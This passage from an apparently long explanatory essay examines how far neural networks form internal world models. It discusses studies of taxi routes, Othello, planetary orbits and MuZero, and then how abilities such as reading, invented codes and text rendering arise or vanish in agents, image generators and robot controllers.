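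When the network learned about new cities from questions about angles, it could also answer other kinds of questions about them, but when it learned from questions about distance, it could answer only distance questions. The training data don't explain this limitation, because a new city's distances from three known cities determine its position, provided that the three are not in a straight line.

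Distance questions also did harm when Park combined them with another task. Networks fine-tuned on such a pair consistently did worse than networks fine-tuned on just one of the two tasks, whichever gave the better result on a given test. Park then fitted a linear probe to the original cities and used it to locate the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning included distance questions. When Atlantis was part of the original training data, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the middle of the ocean was not the problem. A wider network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

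Networks trained only on distance also had the representations least similar to those of the other single-task networks. Park calls tasks like this "divergent" and proposes that fine-tuning on them stores new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the representation that the distance task uses but that probes on the shared map don't reveal. If that is right, the network trained on all seven tasks had more than one way to represent a city's position, although one map would have been enough for every question. Park did not locate these spaces or intervene on them, and describes the evidence as correlational.

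## Internal models less complete than the performance suggests

Park's network was accurate on its original cities, but it failed to add some new cities to its map. Other researchers have found similar gaps, usually by testing networks on tasks slightly different from the ones they were trained on.

### Legal turns and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then lists the compass directions from one to the other. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

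When given new pairs of origin and destination, all three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. They kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when a route was impossible without one. The map from the random-walk network included streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

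Measuring how often a network predicts a legal next move can miss gaps in its internal model of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, 1,000 rows and no winner. A player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A network may therefore need almost no model of the game to predict legal moves nearly perfectly, even though perfect prediction would require a complete one.

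### Same state, same future

Their own tests cover longer continuations. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination. Routes that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and routes that lead to different states should allow at least some different ones. The researchers count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

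The compression test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different states and compares the differences the network draws between them with the real ones. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network draws. All figures are percentages.

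| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The compression test is strict because it samples 30 complete continuations and the network fails if its outputs are inconsistent on even one. If inconsistencies were spread evenly, a score of 50% would mean that only about 2.3% of continuations produced an inconsistency.

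Some failures may also reflect what the networks had to learn. A network trained on shortest routes should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, even though this lowers its recall. With simulated traffic, the route so far gives clues about which streets are slow, so a good predictor should sometimes treat two routes to the same corner differently. Neither explanation seems to apply to the random-walk network's failures at compression.

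Detours are a more practical test. As a network wrote out a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

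The training routes for the first network averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have no detours, which is close to the 69% that stayed valid. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make a route invalid.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. This overstates the effect on the random-walk network, which still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns could be replaced.

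The same contrast appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both parts of the distinction test. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, only 66% of its games stayed legal. In MIT's article, Vafa suggests that random games expose a network to the bad moves that champions avoid. A network's internal model may therefore be incomplete because its training data never covered the missing parts.

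### Orbits without a law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate (R² above 0.9999).

They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

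In a larger test, the researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's force predictions for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

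Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search may find a different poor fit for each sample. The result is therefore good evidence that the network's predictions do not follow any simple force law, but weaker evidence that the network switches between laws.

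Force is also an awkward quantity to test, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit but directly affects the force on it. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In another version, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again failed to find Newton's law.

### Testing what a network learns easily

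This study applies a more general method, the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some functions rather than others from limited data. If a network has learned a world model, it should easily learn new functions of the state in that model. Unlike an ordinary probe, the inductive-bias probe doesn't read the network's activations.

Suppose an agent starts on the first of five squares in a row and, at each step, moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences. A network that has learned to track the agent's position should give both sequences the same label, even if it has seen the label for only one. The researchers repeat this with 100 small datasets, starting from the same trained network each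 time.

Let φ(x) be the true state after sequence x, and let m(x) be the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. The probe has two scores:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first measures how consistently the network treats inputs that share a state, and the second how well it distinguishes inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. For orbits, where states and outputs are continuous, they compare distances between predictions instead. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

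The results for Othello are harder to interpret. The table compares transformers that first learned to predict moves with transformers fine-tuned from random weights. The last three rows give accuracy on questions about the board.

| Test | From random weights | After learning to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
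| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs on the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's bias towards the board by the first two measures, but by the other three it made questions about the board much easier to learn. One reason may be that the probe gives random labels to whole boards. A network that represents boards square by square may tend to give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, and D-IB counts this as a failure to distinguish them.

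Vafa and colleagues also found that the network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board, which is sufficient for predicting the next move.

### Kepler or Newton

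Even if the network did not learn Newton's law, it may have everything its task needs. In these simulations, planets do not affect one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse. Kepler predicted planets' positions from such ellipses decades before Newton explained them. According to the study's appendix, the researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time.

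In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) retested the idea with a simpler set of orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so its input didn't show which tokens represented nearby positions. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered position only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

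They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions has too little history to fit an ellipse reliably from noisy data, but it can estimate the planet's motion and apply a force. A network given 100 can fit the ellipse and continue along it. Networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, so good performance didn't require a law of force, and using one was the less accurate method here.

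These linear probes don't show which quantities produce the predictions. The simplified data also used the same solar mass throughout. Still, the retest suggests that the earlier failure depended partly on how the network received its data and did not reflect a general limit of transformers.

### Many small rules in place of one algorithm

A network can also represent the right state but calculate it piecemeal. The Othello networks' board representations are accurate and affect their predictions. But jylin04 (2024) reports in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that one such network calculates the board from many independent rules, each covering a few squares.

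*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes two of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is a guess, since the rule doesn't check the colours of the discs, and the move to A4 might have been legal because of a different line. Another unit marks B4 as empty if no one had moved there before the move to A4. The rules sometimes contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board.

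The post is an interim report, and it does not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm. It describes how the network calculates the board, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that the network represents the board. A collection of rules can still produce coherent behaviour. The network trained on random games passed both of Vafa and colleagues' tests and kept nearly all its games legal despite frequent forced moves.

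### Models that serve a goal

Some incomplete models are incomplete by design. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari video games, plans with a transition model of its own. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, gives the model in three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

In MuZero, the function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. For each imagined action a, g predicts the reward r and the next internal state. The function f produces p, the probabilities of choosing each action, and v, an estimate of future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in keeping with value equivalence, MuZero is trained only to predict the quantities that matter for planning.

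MuZero's learned model works very well for playing games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero scored 713,387 in the Atari game Alien, compared with 6,371 for a human player.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that MuZero's model has trouble evaluating policies it hasn't encountered. This is a weakness because planning is meant to improve on the current policy, which requires estimating the results of acting differently. MuZero partly avoids the problem by using its current policy to guide the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. It can therefore work with a less broadly accurate model than a planner that searched everywhere would need, but the model's limits also restrict how much planning can improve the policy.

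Something similar may happen in language models. Li, Cao and Cheung reported in 2024 that language models fine-tuned to act keep abstractions related to their goal and drop other dynamics of the environment. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a parallel in agents that track their surroundings with explicit programs. One program, used to find and move an object, stores the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the stage of the task. Hiding most groups of these variables significantly lowered success, by up to 36.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the agents use the variables they keep, but those variables are in programs, not in a network's activations.

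### What the sceptics conclude

Mitchell initially doubted the Othello evidence because a two-layer probe might have computed the board state on its own. The later success of linear probes impressed her, and she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. She nevertheless concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still lacking. She thinks even the successes in narrow domains may depend on large collections of specific rules that work well in familiar cases but fail in sufficiently new ones.

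She also suggests that people might differ because our limited memory, speed and energy may force us to form compact models, while a large network has room for an enormous number of rules. Spare capacity doesn't always stop a network from finding a compact solution, since Song and Ye's networks often learned the rule for division even when they had room to memorise the answers.

Mitchell's example that the Othello network can't easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board is less persuasive, because the network's input has tokens for only 60 squares. Even if it used a perfect algorithm for the game, it would have no way to receive moves on the extra squares.

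One reply is that a partial model still counts as a model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Andreas, which runs from a lookup table to a map, an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets' motions) and a full simulator. We can answer fewer questions with a map of the solar system than with an orrery, but we can't use an orrery to work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. By this standard, it is more useful to ask which questions a network's internal model can be used to answer than whether the network has one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly credits the Othello network with real understanding of the board's changing state, while accepting that its accuracy is uneven and that the wider world may be much harder to track.

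Model size and the breadth of training data might matter too. The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from only one kind of data. But Vafa and colleagues also tested larger language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet it passed the compression test only 21% of the time, because it often accepted a statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after an equivalent set.

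In the orbit study, the researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were advanced reasoning models in 2025. They gave each model 450 positions from a solar system and the force at ten of them, without explaining what the numbers meant, and asked for the forces at the other positions. Most results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three models. The models also had to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces, which is different from applying Newton's law when asked.

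Finally, a network can fail at a task even when the relevant information is present. In the network that couldn't handle detours, a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. That figure is for ordinary routes, so the information may have been lost after a detour. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that language models may form representations of a situation described in their input but be unable to use them for later predictions. Failure on a behavioural test is therefore poor evidence that a representation is absent, although such tests are good evidence about what a network can do with its internal model.

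### Missing and surplus structure in the same network

The sceptics' findings don't necessarily contradict the claim in *From Tokens to States* (2026) that language models develop internal world models far richer than their training objective requires, because a network that lacks some of the structure its task requires can still contain unnecessary structure. However, the paper's clearest example, the Othello board, doesn't support the claim well, because predicting legal moves requires most of the information about the board.

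Suppose a layer can only copy or drop bits, and the network needs its output to compute b₁ XOR b₂. If the layer keeps b₁, b₃ and b₄, it holds three bits when two would be enough, but it lacks b₂, so the network can only guess the answer. A probe that found the surplus bits b₃ and b₄ would suggest a rich internal model, even though a test of the network's answers would suggest a poor one.

Park's network may be a real example. If it stored some new cities in hidden spaces, it had a surplus second way of representing position but lacked those cities' positions on the shared map, which the other tasks needed.

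## How language and other abilities come along with a task

Besides surplus structure, training can give a network a whole ability that nobody scored, such as reading signs or describing photographs. This is a bundled capability, and it can arise in at least four ways.

An ability may come along with a task because it helps with that task. It may also share parts with a skill the task needs, as when the lower layers of Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier made it easier to train a network to identify people. The multi-task theorem gives one reason networks would share parts. The data the network has to predict may contain products of the ability, as customer reviews contain opinions. Or the ability may be left over from earlier training on something else.

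Language involves several abilities. Reading is using words to find out about something else, such as the way to an office. Internal prediction is expecting certain words to come next. Production is outputting words, either because they are likely in the context or because they serve a goal. A station's recorded announcement system produces words without reading any, so finding one of these abilities in a network is weak evidence of the others.

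### An agent that learned to read a floor plan

Can an agent learn to read if its only reward is for reaching an office? Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set four criteria for a fair test:

- The environment contains language.
- The language helps the agent. It therefore has to vary, because an agent can simply memorise where an unchanging sign leads.
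- The agent can solve the task without language. Otherwise the task would in effect prescribe reading.
- The agent sees the language as raw pixels and not as ready-made word tokens.

They knew of no environment that met all four, so they built one. In the main version, 12 rooms lie along two hallways, and the agent has to enter the blue room. It gets a reward of 1 for doing so and loses 0.1 for every time step. The room colours change from building to building. At one spot, the agent can see a floor plan, which is a picture of a phrase such as "the second office in the third row" or "left of the top right corner".

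In each building, the agent has one episode to explore before the episode that counts. Time spent exploring doesn't affect the final score, so checking every room is as good a strategy as reading the floor plan, which earns no reward in itself.

The training algorithm, DREAM, splits the job between two policies. The first learns to walk to the blue office when it receives a compressed code for the building. The compression removes details that this policy doesn't need, so the code should mostly give the office's location. The second policy explores, and training rewards it for episodes that reveal the code. Training therefore rewards the exploring policy for finding out where the office is, which is a much more direct signal than a reward for arriving, although nothing rewards reading itself.

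Reading the floor plan usually gives more information than checking a single room. If each of the 12 rooms is equally likely to be the blue one, learning its location from the plan provides log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Checking one room and finding that it isn't blue provides log₂(12/11), or about 0.13 bits.

The agent learned to visit the floor plan during exploration and then walk straight to the right office. It lost a little reward by moving clumsily, such as trying to open a door before reaching it. The first policy had seen demonstrations of shortest paths, but the exploring policy had not, so it learned to visit the floor plan without imitating them.

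### How well it reads

Liu and colleagues then tested the agent on phrases it had never seen by removing every floor plan containing "3rd office in the 2nd row" from training, including longer descriptions built on that phrase. The agent still found the right offices. It also used written plans almost perfectly in a building where the offices were twice as far apart, although it had seen that layout only with pictorial plans. It had therefore not just memorised a fixed walk for each phrase.

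The agent did less well with longer chains of directions. After training on descriptions with zero, one or three relative steps, it was tested on descriptions with two, such as "Above the office left of the top right corner". It found the right office only about 37% of the time, and reached either that office or one next to it 80% of the time. If the rooms form four rows of three, random choices would score about 8% and 32%, so the agent was clearly using the words. But someone who had a general rule for "left of" and had practised with one and three steps would have no trouble with two.

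To check that the agent distinguished individual words, the researchers froze its representation of the floor plan and trained a small recurrent network, or probe, to recover the text from it. On new descriptions, the probe's perplexity was 1.1, where 1 would mean certainty about every word, compared with 4.65 when the agent's network was untrained. Because the probe can learn the grammar of the phrases by itself, the difference between the two figures matters more than the low perplexity alone.

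This seems to be more than the task needs, because "the top left corner" and "the first office in the first row" lead to the same door, so an agent could discard the difference in wording. But at the stage the probe read, the network may not have worked out the location yet, so it may still have needed the words.

In tests with pictorial floor plans instead of written ones, the agent learned to read the plan only under some conditions. When the training set contained only five buildings, the agent stopped visiting the plan and checked a few offices instead. The colours of a few rooms are enough to tell five known buildings apart, but this strategy fails in a new building. With ten or more buildings, the agent used the plan. Agents trained with three other algorithms never learned to read it and checked too few offices to find the blue one reliably.

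Those three algorithms may have failed because training doesn't reinforce visits to the floor plan until the agent can use it, and the agent can't learn to use it without visiting it. DREAM avoids this problem by rewarding the agent separately for gathering information. An agent therefore won't necessarily learn to read just because reading would help with its task.

An agent could get the same final score without reading by checking every room, but the trained agent relies on reading. The experiment could not test whether the agent can produce language, because its only actions were moving, turning, and opening or closing doors. Its training also did not include predicting the next word.

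### Abilities assembled from shared parts

In most work on agents and language, the task directly requires understanding instructions. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) used such a task to study how far an agent can recombine what it has learned. The agent moved around a simulated room and received written commands such as "find a pencil". It practised finding every object in a set but lifting only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. An agent that had practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or tray could place the rest there more than 90% of the time.

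The agent had been scored on tasks that taught it the parts of "lift a pencil", though never on that command itself. Combining parts this way isn't automatic. The agent also learned commands of the form "find something that is not a box", and Hill and colleagues tested these with objects that had never appeared in a negated command. After practice with six objects, it was right only 40% of the time, worse than choosing at random between the two objects in the room. They suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. Practice with 100 objects raised accuracy to 78%.

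In another of the paper's tasks, the agent could play without language, but not as well. A small grid held four objects of one type and four of another, and only one type earned points. An agent that read the name of the right type could collect all four points every time. Without the name, the best strategy was to guess, which earned four points half the time and none otherwise, for an average of two. Because the top score requires reading, this task would fail the third criterion for the office test.

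### Codes that agents invent

When agents need to cooperate on a task, communication can help them even if nobody gives them a language. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) trained simulated agents that each had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark. The agents all shared one reward, and each could send any of 20 symbols that had no assigned meanings.

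The agents settled on separate symbols for actions, landmarks and one another. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it because the task didn't need one.

The agents could also communicate usefully without symbols or anything else resembling language. When the researchers turned symbols off but let agents see where others were looking, the agents pointed with their gaze. When the researchers hid gaze too, one agent led the other to the landmark. If the second agent couldn't see the first at all, the first pushed it.

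Mordatch and Abbeel gave their agents an added reward for predicting one another's goals, which encourages clear messages, and another for using few symbols. The agents' code was therefore less of a byproduct than the reading in the office experiment.

Invented codes can also be very unlike human languages. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which one network sees two photographs and sends a symbol to tell another which one is the target. The photographs covered about 500 kinds of object, but the networks had probably learned to compare superficial properties such as brightness, rather than to name objects such as "dog" or "car". After training on photographs, they could play almost as well with patches of random noise. Two symbols could be enough for such comparisons.

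In another game, networks used the longest messages for the most frequent inputs, the opposite of the pattern in human languages. Long messages are easier to tell apart, and training did not penalize length. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that agents develop a code sufficient for their task, and that expecting it to have other desirable properties is wishful thinking.

### A code for rules, learned from reward

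A harder task is to send a message that conveys a rule. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, gave one network, the speaker, a few worked examples of a change to a coloured grid, such as rotating it, letting its coloured cells fall and then recolouring some of them. The speaker sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network received only the symbols and a new grid, and had to make the same change to it.

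Capone tested three-step changes that had not appeared in training. Only 100 of the 300 held-out changes were actually new, because training also rotated, reflected and recoloured its examples, and two differently described rules can have the same effect. On these new changes, the second network got the entire grid right 15.8% of the time when the speaker learned only from reward, and 19.1% of the time when error gradients could pass back through the symbols. Sending unrestricted vectors of numbers gave about the same result, 19.2%.

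Performance depended on the content of the messages. When Capone replaced a message in the code learned from reward with one from another episode, the share of correct cells on held-out two-step changes fell from 81% to 36%. A new listener also learned that code from a frozen speaker and then solved 11–12% of the new three-step changes, compared with 0.4% when the messages were shuffled.

Learning from reward was fragile, though. When all the rules appeared from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message every time and success fell to 2.3%. A listener learns to ignore uninformative messages, and then changing the message no longer affects the reward. Introducing the rules in stages prevented this, as did a term in the speaker's training that favoured messages varying with the examples. The speaker also needed visual features that it had learned separately. As in the office experiment,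 training could fail to produce communication even when communicating would have helped.

The messages had enough capacity, since eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 can carry 40 bits and a sequence of three steps chosen from the 30 available operations takes at most 15. Yet in a larger test with 239 families of rules, the speaker trained on reward used only about 50 different messages. It also grouped the rules in ways that had little in common with how people describe them in English.

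These invented codes involve both production and a kind of reading, since one network sends a message and another acts on it, but they give no reason to expect English to emerge. Capone also tried the game with two copies of a small pretrained language model, using symbols that had no English meaning. The code still collapsed in all eight runs without the extra term, so pretraining on human language wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

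### Words inside generated pictures

A network can learn English more easily if its training data contains English. Image and video generators learn from pictures that include shop signs, labels and pages of text, so they have to reproduce words even though most of each picture has nothing to do with language.

Training puts little pressure on an image generator to spell correctly. Five letters contain at most 5 × log₂ 26, or about 23.5 bits, while a picture with a million pixels and one bit of unpredictable detail in each contains a million bits. A network that learned to draw convincing letter-like shapes could get very close to the lowest possible loss without knowing any words. The exact comparison depends on the loss, but any loss that treats all pixels alike will give spelling little weight.

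Recent video generators can produce a convincing scene but get the text in it wrong. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them with 300 prompts that specified both a scene and the words that should appear in it. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the text, divided by the number requested and capped at 1. The best generator, Wan 3.0, scored 0.250, followed by MiniMax H3 at 0.447 and Seedance 2.5 at 0.641. The other eight scored 0.88 or above.

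Two of the generators, Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0, met about 79% of the requirements for scene and motion. But Kling's text was almost entirely wrong, with a word error rate of 0.979. Kling had evidently learned what writing looks like, since the automated judge could read at least some text on about 80% of the surfaces it checked.

Generators render text more accurately in still images. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that leading generators get about 83–87% of the words right on a test that asks for two to five separate pieces of text in a picture. All of them become less accurate as the number of pieces grows.

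These results are only partial evidence that language comes along with predicted data, because some developers work on text deliberately. Huang and colleagues mention one generator with an added component for encoding written characters, and a project that trained another on artificial videos full of text. The generators also respond to written prompts, which gives them a second source of language.

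The tests measure a narrow kind of language production, because the prompt supplies every word. A generator can pass by copying those words, without predicting how a sentence should continue. A better test of internal prediction would be to ask for "a busy street" and check whether the shop signs make sense when the prompt doesn't specify their wording. Even then, the generator could have memorised the shape of a sensible sign such as "OPEN".

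### What remains of language in robot controllers

Engineers often build robot controllers by taking a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. If the model kept its language ability through this training, the resulting controller should still be able to describe what it sees.

Robot controllers derived from vision-language models mostly can't describe images. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision-language model PaliGemma with two controllers derived from it, and with a mixture of the original weights and those of one controller. Caption quality is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with captions written by people. The last column is the average success rate over three sets of simulated robot tasks.

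| Model | Caption quality | Questions answered correctly (%) | Robot tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, before robot training | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0 |
| Controller π₀-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80 |
| Controller π₀.₅ | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91 |
| PaliGemma mixed with π₀.₅ | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90 |

The captions from π₀.₅ still contained some appropriate words, such as "Kitchen pan", but were not coherent. The mixture recovered most of the lost ability, but this doesn't show that the controller had retained it, because mixing puts PaliGemma's own weights back.

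The controller and the mixture complete about the same share of robot tasks, so the ability to write captions is not necessary for these tasks and does not hinder them much. Deliberately removing an unneeded skill without damaging the others is harder.

Some of the loss may be in the ability to answer questions rather than the ability to recognise objects. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot training reduced another model's score on POPE from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so random answers would be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. *TwinBrainVLA* concludes that training had overwritten the features needed for the questions, but the score can't establish that. Probes on the controller's activations would be a better test.

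The controllers also still receive written instructions and act on them, so they may keep some ability to read even after losing the ability to produce language. However, success on the tasks doesn't show how much they read, because a controller can ignore the words if only one job makes sense in a given scene.

That possibility may explain when a model keeps its language ability. A standard controller in *LangForce* (2026) could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even when it received only text. Another controller kept this ability after training with an objective that made its actions depend strongly on the instructions. *Actions as Language* (2025) instead describes the robot's movements in ordinary words, so that the model keeps producing language as it learns to act. The paper reports that the model could still answer questions about pictures and follow instructions in several languages.

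Both papers evaluate their own methods, but both suggest that leftover abilities last longer when the new training keeps using them. Adding some of the old kind of training isn't always enough to preserve them, as *TwinBrainVLA* found when half of the examples were general questions about pictures.

### A factory where people talk

Suppose a network receives every sensor reading in a factory, including sound, video, belt speeds and temperatures, and learns to predict the next readings. The workers talk to each other, but nobody scores the network on language. When does predicting the readings require it to model the workers' sentences?

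A network trained to predict a microphone's readings nearly always has to learn language to reach the lowest possible loss. After a worker says "pass me the", for example, the next sounds depend on which words are likely to follow. But knowing language reduces the loss very little. Suppose people say 2.5 words per second and knowing the language reduces the loss by 5 bits per word, or 12.5 bits per second. If the microphone takes 16,000 readings per second, each with 4 bits of unpredictable noise, the noise adds 64,000 bits per second. A network that knew no language could then be within about 0.02% of the lowest loss for that microphone, so language, like the coefficient in Vakalis's experiment, would be needed for the lowest loss but not for a very low one.

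Language also helps to predict other sensors. Suppose the belt stops in 1% of ten-second periods. A stop that comes without warning adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the loss. If someone has just said "stop the line" and the network gives a stop a probability of 90%, the stop adds only 0.15 bits. This reduction is also small compared with the loss from the microphone's noise, but it could be most of the loss for the belt sensor, whose readings hardly change otherwise. If the engineers gave every sensor equal weight, learning what the words mean would reduce the total loss by a much larger share.

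The network might still not need to understand sentences. If the workers use a dozen fixed shouts, it can learn a dozen sounds. It needs grammar for remarks such as "don't stop the line until Ana is back", which contains the command "stop the line" but means the opposite. If a vibration sensor detects every jam before anyone speaks, the network needs neither the sounds nor the grammar, because, as with the five buildings, an easier source of the same information can remove the reason to learn language.

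### From predicting speech to using it

If the network did learn all this, it would have internal prediction, and also reading, in the sense that words would change its predictions about belts. If we played its predicted sounds through a loudspeaker, we would hear plausible factory talk. This would be language production, but only by imitation, because we would hear "stop the line" about as often as the workers say it, whether or not stopping was a good idea.

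To speak for a purpose, the system needs a goal and a way to choose words that serve that goal. It also has to predict what will happen if it speaks, which is different from predicting what tends to happen after people speak. Suppose the belt stops automatically when it jams, and workers who hear it slowing down shout "it's stopping!" The network would correctly learn to expect a stop after the shout, but it could not stop the belt by shouting the same words. Recordings in which only people speak may not be enough to distinguish words that cause events from words that only accompany them, so the system might have to try speaking and observe the results.

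Lazaridou and Baroni made the stronger claim in 2020 that an agent by definition can't learn to interact from passive exposure to data, even records of interactions. Mordatch and Abbeel similarly argue that imitating language doesn't teach a system why language exists. Passive prediction doesn't guarantee purposeful speech, but today's language models learn mostly by predicting text and hold useful conversations after comparatively little further training. Recordings of people making requests, and of how others responded, contain a lot of information about which words get the desired response. The network in the factory might therefore need only a goal and some practice to speak purposefully.

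### The same factory without sound

Without the microphones, the data still contain some language, because the cameras record signs, screens and moving lips. If the cameras are also removed, only belt speeds, temperatures and switch states remain.

Speech still affects these readings as a latent variable, because people stop the belt when asked. A good predictor may have to represent some of the consequences of speech, but not the sentences. "Stop the line" and "shut it down" lead to the same readings, so distinguishing them would not improve the network's predictions. Suppose 80% of stops last ten minutes and the others last until morning, depending on what the supervisor said. When the belt stops, the best prediction gives these outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the belt is still off after eleven minutes, it will stay off until morning, and a network that predicts this has inferred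 the relevant part of the order without any words.

The network couldn't learn English from these readings, even with unlimited computing power. If everyone in the factory switched to Finnish but kept making the same requests at the same times, every reading could stay the same. The data contain no information about which vocabulary people used, so the network couldn't learn to read or speak either language.

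The silent system could still learn to communicate. If we gave it control of a lamp and rewarded it for keeping the belt running, and if the workers learned to respond, it might develop a signal for an approaching jam. Like the codes in the experiments with invented symbols, this signal would be sufficient for the job and unrelated to English. The system could acquire English only from outside, for instance if the engineers had built it from a language model. Judging by the robot controllers, it would probably lose much of that English if it were then trained only on belt speeds and temperatures.

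## Isolating one skill from the rest of a network

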